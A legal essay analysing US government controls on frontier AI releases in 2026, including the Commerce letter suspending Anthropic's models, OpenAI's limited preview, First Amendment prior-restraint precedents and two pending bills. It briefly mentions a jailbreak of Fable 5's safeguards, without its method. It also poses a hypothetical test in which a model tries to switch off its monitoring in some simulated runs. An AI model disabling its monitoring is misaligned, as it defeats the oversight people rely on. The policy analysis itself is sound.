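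*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government could have a model for up to 30 days before those partners did, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

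Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer gives developers less protection than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue officials merely for ignoring the disclaimer.

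Early descriptions of the order differed in emphasis. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the review window and the classified tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more weight to the order being voluntary and warned that the review would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part.

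### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added cybersecurity safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an individual license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026).

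Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

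The letter did mention, in general terms, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, on terms described in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and promised the government access to frontier models before release. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement "should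 circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane represented a company that sued over the order, so its criticism is not neutral, but the reservation is in Lutnick's own words.

The June 12 letter imposed a license in the ordinary sense. Fable 5 was already public, so the letter first cut off access and then required approval for anyone who wanted it restored. If the First Amendment protects access to these models, the letter had serious defects under *Freedman*. It set no deadline for deciding applications, and the government did not have to go to court. The export statute also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, although courts can usually still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The restriction lasted 18 days,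 but nobody could have known on June 12 that it would be so short.

The government can reasonably reply that Lutnick restricted exports of a hacking tool, much as earlier officials had restricted encryption code, and that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. On this view, Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. That argument weakened over time, because officials soon knew that the order had cut off Americans, yet they kept it in force for Fable 5.

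### When a request is a threat

OpenAI received no such order. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for the limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". These statements all appear in Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, where he is vice president for technology policy.

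The Supreme Court first examined requests like this at length in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, so it wrote to distributors on official stationery. It listed books it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18, thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also gave its lists to the police.

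One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what the firm had done in response. The firm stopped filling orders for the listed books and took unsold copies back from stores, and four publishers sued.

Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which distributors could legally ignore. Justice Brennan, who later wrote *Freedman*, answered that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court held that the notices were a system of prior restraint. In some ways this system was worse than official licensing, because the distributor got no hearing, no judge reviewed the list, and "objectionable" could mean almost anything. But Brennan still allowed officials to consult privately with a distributor in a genuine effort to help it comply with the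 law.

The Court returned to this problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. The NRA alleged in its complaint that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. Some of the NRA's insurance programs did violate New York law.

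The justices unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA for promoting guns. The Court asked whether a reasonable person would understand her words as a threat of government action. It considered her tone, her authority over the insurer, how the insurer reacted, and whether she mentioned consequences, and it treated no single factor as decisive. An offer of leniency could be as coercive as a threat, because the insurer would understand what would happen if it refused.

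### Was OpenAI asked or told?

Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. On this view, Lutnick did not have to threaten OpenAI because OpenAI had just watched what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limited launch it did not want and opened the model to everyone only after officials agreed.

Under *Vullo*, the government's authority would count strongly for OpenAI. The Commerce Department had shown it was willing to restrict a model within hours, under threat of criminal penalties. Altman's post suggests that OpenAI would have launched more widely without the request. There is much less evidence about the request's tone or whether it mentioned consequences, because neither side has published it. A request for help protecting hospitals would seem much less coercive than one that asked whether OpenAI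 had read Lutnick's letter.

The administration calls the system voluntary, and some evidence supports this. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to their models, so they cannot have been reacting to the June 12 letter. Anthropic had already held Mythos back on its own. A company may also want NSA experts to find problems its own staff would miss, or want defenders to repair their software before criminals get the model. OpenAI called its preview "the strongest path to broader availability", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

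That phrase could mean that a company cooperates because early testing makes a launch smoother, or because it expects officials to stop the launch if it refuses.

Anthropic's experience is also an imperfect example of Conner's claim that a program is not voluntary when the government punishes companies for refusing its requests. If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic had cooperated before it released Fable 5 and had the government's approval. The letter therefore showed other developers that officials could stop a model, but not that they would do so because a company had refused to take part in a review.

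The June 30 letter is stronger evidence of coercion, at least for Anthropic. The company had promised to work with the government on future releases, and Lutnick could restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. That threat is in writing, while other developers may face an implied one. A court could reasonably find that the same review is voluntary for Google and close to mandatory for Anthropic, and that it is doubtful whether the review is voluntary for OpenAI.

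Even a clear threat would not by itself establish a First Amendment violation. Under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, officials may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. If releasing a model is not protected, or if the government could lawfully require the same delay, an agency that pressures a developer to accept the delay may exceed its powers without violating the First Amendment.

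*Vullo* also concerned an official who allegedly wanted to punish a political view, and nothing public suggests that officials delayed GPT-5.6 because of its opinions. *Bantam Books* is a closer match because the commission reviewed individual books and did not object to anyone's politics. A developer relying on it would still have to persuade a judge that a model is enough like a book.

Anthropic could avoid that difficulty by arguing retaliation. Earlier in 2026, it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. If Lutnick sent the June 12 letter to punish the company for its own public statements, the First Amendment would protect it whether or not a model's outputs are speech. But the company would need evidence of that motive, and the jailbreak report gave officials another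 reason to act. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it when Conner returned to the subject on October 13. At that point, it was unclear who had access to the framework or which models it covered.

*Lakewood* requires binding limits on officials who license speech. A secret framework might contain strict limits, but a developer that has not seen them does not know what it must do and may give up more than officials would have demanded. It might add a filter that blocks harmless questions about computer security, or remove a model's sharper political answers. If officials refuse a release, the developer also cannot check their reasons against the rules.

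Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about the June 12 order in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They wanted to know whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and who would decide when to restore access. A judge applying *Lakewood* would ask much the same questions. Anthropic believed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet GPT-5.5 stayed available. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as something more alarming in a classified report. But without a published standard, an outsider cannot tell that from favoritism, just as nobody could explain why Forsyth County charged the Nationalist Movement more than the Girl Scouts.

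The government has a legitimate reason to keep part of the system secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and criminals might learn about unrepaired flaws. But an examiner can publish an exam's subjects and passing score without revealing the questions. The government could likewise publish which capabilities it tests for, how long a review may last, who makes the decision and how to appeal. If a developer challenged the classified results, a judge could examine them privately.

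Officials could also favor one political party when choosing trusted partners. Conner imagines them giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while the Democratic National Committee waits. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it is a good example of the danger in *Lakewood* because officials could do it without refusing to approve anything, and the committee left waiting might never find out.

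The voluntary label makes the review hard to challenge. A plaintiff who attacks a permit law on its face can point to the words that give an official too much power. Executive Order 14409 has no such words, and a court would probably refuse to apply *Lakewood* until the plaintiff proved that the review was mandatory in practice. That proof would have to come largely from private conversations and an unpublished document.

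### The customer that sued

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the United States over the June 12 order in federal court in Washington, D.C. The company used Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its software developers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

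Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the APA. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), which summarizes the complaint, lists only these statutory grounds and no First Amendment claim. The summary may be incomplete, but the case was evidently about the department's powers rather than about licensing speech.

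The statutory argument was serious. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated giving someone access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, but applied the restriction to every foreigner, including Legion's Canadian programmers.

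Judges usually avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so Legion could have won without a ruling on whether the order was a prior restraint. A ruling that export controls do not reach hosted models would still have mattered to other developers, because it would have made a threat to use those controls less frightening.

No court decided any of this because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on July 31. Legion might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List after he sued and declared that it would not put him back on based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held that this did not end the case because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing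 again. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license. But it had regained access to the model and had little commercial reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

### Why developers may stay out of court

While its models were still offline, Anthropic said in a statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Anthropic's staff were meeting officials almost every day, and a lawsuit might have ended those talks. The company had also filed confidentially to go public.

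Timing also discourages lawsuits. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview and the reported green light. A court would have had to act very quickly to help, and it could not restore the first two weeks after a launch. Damages would be hard to win afterward, because the Supreme Court has almost eliminated damages suits against federal officials for First Amendment violations. The Second Circuit later granted immunity from the NRA's damages claim even to Vullo, a state official.

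In *Freedman*, Brennan noted that a film exhibitor may have too little at stake in any one film to justify suing. A large AI developer can afford to sue, but the government is also its customer, its tester and the regulator of its next model, so the company may sensibly accept a short delay to keep those relationships.

Anthropic does sometimes sue, as it did when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. The label threatened to exclude it from military work for much longer than 18 days. A California judge seemed unconvinced that the label was not retaliation, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. In Washington, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic asked for reconsideration (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Other developers can see that a company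 may fight the government for months and still lose the military work.

Customers may be better placed to sue. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued even though the notices went to the distributor. The Court allowed this partly because a distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to challenge the notices. Legion was in a similar position because it lost Fable 5 under an order addressed to someone else.

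A customer would find it harder to challenge a request like the one to OpenAI. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue for an injunction, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure caused the removals or was likely to cause more. Altman's post would give an OpenAI customer good evidence of what caused the GPT-5.6 delay. The customer would still have to show that officials were likely to pressure OpenAI again, and the model would probably be available to everyone by the time the customer filed.

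## What must the government prove to stop a release?

Even an office with short deadlines, definite standards and prompt court review needs a lawful reason to refuse a model. Maryland's film censors could refuse obscene films because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. No court has recognized a similar category of unprotected AI models. If releasing a model is protected speech and an office refuses a model because of its answers to users, the government must show either that those answers fall into an existing unprotected category or that the danger justifies stopping protected speech. The government would have much less to prove if a court found the test content-neutral and applied *O'Brien*.

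### What the film censors could refuse

Under *Freedman*, the censor had to prove in court that a film was "unprotected expression". Maryland's statute let the board refuse obscene films, but also films that tended to corrupt morals or incite crime, including any that taught methods of using narcotics. The narcotics provision was the closest the statute came to a rule against dangerous instructions, but the U.S. Supreme Court expressed no view on it.

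Six years after *Freedman*, Justice Brennan explained in a footnote why the case did not help the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. *Freedman* allowed a brief hold on a film because the film might turn out to be obscene and therefore unprotected. Everyone agreed that the First Amendment protected what the newspapers wanted to print, so the court had no similar question to decide.

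A developer would quote this footnote against a pre-release approval requirement. The government could answer that Brennan wrote only for himself and that the Court later applied *Freedman* to professional fundraisers, whose speech is protected. But North Carolina did not license fundraisers in order to decide what they could say.

### Troopships and the Pentagon Papers

The best-known exception to the rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In the fall of 1927, *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet, published nine issues that accused the police chief of taking graft and having illicit dealings with gangsters. A judge shut the paper down under a Minnesota law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law as censorship.

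Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that the protection against prior restraint had limits. In wartime, for example, a government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. He did not explain how far such exceptions extend, and later cases did little to clarify them, as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* notes.

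The danger in the troopship example is easy to trace, because an enemy who reads the sailing date knows when to send a submarine. A model that explains how to culture a pathogen leads less directly to harm, because a reader would still have to act on the answer.

In June 1971, the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6-3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after the argument. In an unsigned, three-paragraph opinion, the Court presumed that a prior restraint is unconstitutional and found that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying one.

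The standard lawyers usually quote comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice White. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher mistakenly credit these words to the Court's unsigned opinion. Stewart's words are still influential because the newspapers needed his vote or White's to win.

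Brennan would have required even more. The government would have to prove, even for a temporary order, that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like danger to a ship already at sea.

Stewart and White both stressed that Congress had not authorized the injunctions. An AI statute could fill that gap, but an executive order or a letter from the commerce secretary could not. Stewart added that courts would still have to decide whether a statute authorizing injunctions was constitutional, so Congress cannot settle the matter by declaring a model dangerous.

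### The hydrogen bomb article

The leading case on dangerous technical information arose from an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine wanted to show that government secrecy gave people a false sense of security. On February 27, 1979, it sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked officials to verify the technical details.

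The department replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act defines that term to include all data on the design of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. The definition covers even information that a private citizen works out alone, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Officials offered to help rewrite that portion of the article, but the magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day.

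The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the two sides to settle and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint a panel of mediators but said he would issue an injunction if either side declined. He issued the injunction in late March and explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979).

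Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get the bomb sooner. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic idea out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

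The magazine argued that anyone could find the information in public sources. Warren agreed that some of it was public but found that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He also thought that picking out the relevant facts and putting them together took expertise. An AI developer might argue that textbooks already contain all the information its model can provide about pathogens. A judge who followed Warren could answer that users would otherwise need expertise to select and combine that information.

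Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act applied. He compared the article to a wartime report of troop movements, which the government could stop under *Near*.

His main reason was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but that error could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

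This reasoning is too broad because it lets a large enough imagined catastrophe outweigh any loss of speech, however unlikely the catastrophe is. The government never has to show that the harm is probable. That is hard to reconcile with Stewart's word "surely", though an office that reviews AI models would find the reasoning attractive. Warren found that the government had also met Stewart's standard, but the danger is not immediate in the ordinary sense if a country still needs factories and scientists before it can build a bomb.

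The injunction did not keep the subject secret for long. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, spent a week in public libraries and published an article about thermonuclear weapons. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a June recording archived by Minnesota's public radio network, MPR (1979), that the court order barred him from even telling people whether Manning's article was accurate. The magazine submitted the article as evidence in its appeal.

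The government dropped its case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about how the hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, because the government no longer had a secret to protect. His decision binds no other judge. It shows that a judge who fears the consequences enough may stop a publication, but it is weak authority for stopping another.

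### When instructions are part of a crime

The government could argue instead that the First Amendment does not protect a model's most dangerous answers. It does not protect speech integral to a crime, such as the words two people use to agree on a robbery. The Lawfare essay defending SB 1047 says the hazardous capabilities listed in that bill would "almost certainly" fall under this exception or under the Supreme Court's decision in *Holder* on aid to terrorists.

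A developer asking for approval has usually not joined anyone's crime. A chemist who teaches a friend to make nerve gas, knowing that the friend plans to use it, is helping with a murder, but someone who writes a chemistry textbook is not, even if a murderer buys a copy. Federal law similarly makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student does. A company that releases a model to millions of strangers may expect a few of them to misuse it but not know which ones.

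The government briefly suggested this kind of argument in *Holder*, but the justices did not consider it because the government had not developed it.

Even if a court accepted the argument, only the dangerous answers would lose protection. Maryland defined obscenity by the dominant effect of a film "considered as a whole", so the censors could ban the whole film. By contrast, a general AI model's instructions for making a weapon might be criminal in some circumstances, but they would not make its help with tax returns or history essays unprotected.

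### A preventive ban on helping terrorists

*Holder* is probably the government's best precedent, because the government won without proving that the speech would lead to an attack. The human rights organization in that case wanted to teach peaceful methods to groups that included the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a militant group fighting the Turkish government.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6-3 to uphold the criminal ban on material support as applied to this training. Chief Justice John Roberts called the law "a preventive measure" because it punished aid that makes attacks more likely. For example, the PKK might use peace talks to recover from a setback and then resume fighting.

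Congress had found that any contribution to such groups helps their crimes, and a State Department official agreed in a sworn statement. Roberts gave these factual judgments considerable weight, because the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when it tries to prevent such harms. But the Court did not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means. Justice Breyer, dissenting, wanted specific evidence that teaching peaceful methods would contribute to terrorism.

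Congress could make similar findings about AI models and biological weapons, based on tests by CAISI and reports from intelligence agencies. Mark and Scher argue that releasing the weights of a dangerous model resembles the training in *Holder*, because it gives dangerous people a resource they would otherwise lack. They also point out that the government had a lighter burden in *Holder* than it would have under Stewart's standard.

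Mark and Scher do not address a serious weakness in the comparison. The law in *Holder* covered only speech directed to or coordinated with groups that the speaker knew were terrorist organizations. Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting the government could restrict independent speech, even if it helped terrorists. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is acting independently in this sense.

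The law was also a criminal ban rather than a licensing requirement, so the organization did not have to submit its lessons to an official. It remained free to say anything it liked about the PKK independently. Requiring approval before release makes every developer wait, including those whose models turn out to be harmless. *Holder* therefore supports the government's reason for refusing a dangerous model more strongly than it supports requiring every developer to get permission.

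### Does a licensing system lower the standard?

Under Mark and Scher's distinction between classic and administrative prior restraints, Stewart's demanding standard would not apply to most decisions about model releases. They think a law classifying AI research as secret would lead to classic restraints, like the injunction against *The Progressive*, and that the government would need hard evidence to meet the standard.

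They consider an approval rule for AI models administrative and far from censorship, because developers may release any model that passes the tests.

When a model fails, the office's refusal stops its release just as Warren's order stopped Morland's article, even if the office followed a careful process. Maryland's board also ran a licensing system, and *Freedman* still required it to prove that a film was unprotected before banning it. A court that classifies the restraint as administrative knows which procedures to expect, but it must still decide what the office has to prove.

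Mark and Scher answer part of this objection by applying strict scrutiny if a court finds the tests content-based. They think the government could satisfy it by defining the risks precisely and showing a compelling interest in national security. This prediction is reasonable, but it rests mainly on *Holder*, which was not a licensing case. They acknowledge that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

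The distinction matters more for the waiting period before a decision. An office cannot prove that a model will do irreparable damage before examining it, so a mandatory wait for every developer would fail immediately if courts treated models like the Pentagon Papers. If courts treated them like films, the office could briefly delay release for testing but would then have to justify a refusal.

### Two test results

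Suppose the office tests two models. In the first test, 20 people with no laboratory training use a model to try to grow a harmless relative of a dangerous virus, and 12 succeed. Another 20 people try with a search engine, and one succeeds. In the second test, a different model works in a simulated company network. It tries to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 1 of 100 for an earlier model.

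The virus result is good evidence that the first model gives working help, but it may not satisfy Stewart. An epidemic would be irreparable, but it would not follow directly or immediately from the release, because someone would have to want to cause one, obtain the dangerous virus and repeat the work with it. Warren would probably have stopped the release anyway, since a lone attacker may need far fewer resources than a country building a hydrogen bomb. A court that extended *Holder* to independent speech could also find the evidence sufficient, because the evidence is more specific than what the justices accepted about lessons in international law.

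The office would still have to explain why it needed to refuse the whole model. Warren's order covered only the technical portions of Morland's article, so the magazine could publish the rest. If the company hosts the model, the office could similarly require it to block the dangerous answers. If that worked, a total refusal would be hard to defend. Users can remove that block from a model with open weights, so the office has a stronger case for refusing one unless the developer can remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself.

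The office should also check whether people can already download another model that gives the same help. If they can, stopping this release may accomplish as little as enforcing the injunction against *The Progressive* after the *Press Connection* had printed a letter containing similar information.

The monitoring result is much weaker evidence of harm. It comes from a simulation, identifies no likely victim or damage, and rests on a difference of two runs in 100, which could easily be chance. It plainly fails Stewart's standard. *Holder* allows officials to act on informed judgment, but the judgment in that case concerned a group whose insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people. Mark and Scher concede that the risk of losing control of an AI system may be too abstract for some courts. Warren's "disparity of risk" would support refusing this release, but it would also support refusing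 almost any highly capable model.

The government might still find the second model easier to regulate, even though the evidence is weaker. Switching off a monitor, like breaking into a server, is something the model does to a computer, so a court could find the test content-neutral and apply *O'Brien*, which would leave the government with less to prove. A few attempts in a simulation might justify more testing or better monitoring, but hardly an indefinite ban.

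The government has stronger evidence for the virus test but probably faces a stricter standard, because a court is more likely to call that test content-based. Congress would therefore do better to make each danger a separate ground for refusal, and specify the evidence each requires, than to let an office refuse any model that poses a "catastrophic risk".

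## Would the leading federal bills satisfy Freedman and Lakewood?

If the First Amendment protects releasing a model, the leading federal bills probably would not fully satisfy *Freedman* and *Lakewood*. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would let developers release a frontier model only if they take part in a government testing program, but it sets no deadline for the tests. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would let developers release models without permission and would set deadlines for officials who want to stop a release. But it would keep most disputes out of court for up to 45 days and would set no deadline for judges to rule.

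Neither bill is close to becoming law. Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee that day. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

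### Does a developer have to pass, or only take part?

S. 2938 covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to "participate in the program" that the Energy Department would set up, and give the department the materials it requests and needs for the program. These could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with both duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

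A developer could release its model once it had taken part in testing. The department would test for risks such as loss of control or weaponization by a foreign adversary, then give the developer a formal report. But the bill sets no passing score and has no provision blocking release after a bad result, so a developer whose model did terribly could release it the next day. On this reading, officials have no permit to refuse, and the bill requires developers to submit to testing but not to obtain approval.

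The bill doesn't define "participate". It directs the program to "offer" testing, which suggests that a developer participates by accepting the offer and cooperating. The department could instead say that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished, and it would have no deadline for finishing them.

Requests for materials could cause the same delay. A developer is out of compliance until it supplies what officials asked for, and a frontier model's training data can be enormous. Officials could then ask for something else, limited only by the requirement that the materials be "necessary to carry out the program". An official who disliked one company could send it repeated requests while asking little of its competitor, the kind of favoritism *Lakewood* is meant to prevent.

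The bill also has a timing problem. The department gets 90 days to create the program, but the ban on deployment has no delayed start. Under a literal reading, nobody could deploy a covered system until the program existed, because nobody could participate in it. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading. But if the department missed its deadline, developers would have to guess whether they could release covered systems.

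S. 2938 provides no special court review. A developer could probably challenge a demand for materials under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and doesn't specify who must prove compliance. A confident developer could also release its model without asking anyone, since the bill requires no certificate. But the fine is at least $1 million a day, so few would risk relying on their own reading of "participate". A university laboratory would be especially cautious, because it could face the same minimum fine as a trillion-dollar company if it adapted a large open model and published the result. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system and counts an open-source release as deployment.

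Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a blog post on the bill, concludes that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate but works as "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty for withholding information. That fairly describes the leverage officials would have. Coyle also thinks the program is certain to grow into active regulation, partly because nothing in the bill forbids it. This is less convincing, because an agency usually needs a statute to give it power, and S. 2938 would require the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including "licensing requirements", to Congress within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

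### A stop order with deadlines

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill, drawn from the Great American AI Act, that proposed audits and transparency reports. Like that earlier draft, the bill would require licenses for auditors but not for models.

The FRONTIER Act contains a small registration requirement. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because of what a model can do. A developer might still cite *Thomas v. Collins*, the case about the union organizer's card, but the requirement is far less restrictive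 than review by Maryland's film board, which could reject films for their content.

The power to stop a model is in section 8, which begins on page 54. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. That is true of its heaviest auditing duties, but section 8 applies to every frontier developer, whatever its size. The process has four steps:

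1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a "preliminary determination", before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides that the danger is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts no more than 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and may appoint the hearing officer. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
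3. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals.
4. **Court.** The developer can then sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days and expedite the case. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

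These procedures are much better than those Anthropic had in June, when a letter shut off two of its models without a deadline, a hearing or details of the concern. An order under section 8 would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state what would end the restriction, and identify any fix that would work. It could also cover only certain users or uses, which helps answer the objection that blocking a whole model over a few dangerous answers restricts too much.

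The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order" at the hearing, but the Secretary also decides who wins that hearing. In court, the judge may suspend or overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice the developer would have to show this, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to persuade a judge.

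| Element | What *Freedman* and *Lakewood* call for | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Definite limits on officials | No ground for refusal; requests must be "necessary" to the program | "Imminent catastrophic risk", defined by listed dangers and amounts of harm |
| Time limit | A short, fixed restraint before court review | None for tests or requests | 45 days, then 90 days with unlimited renewals |
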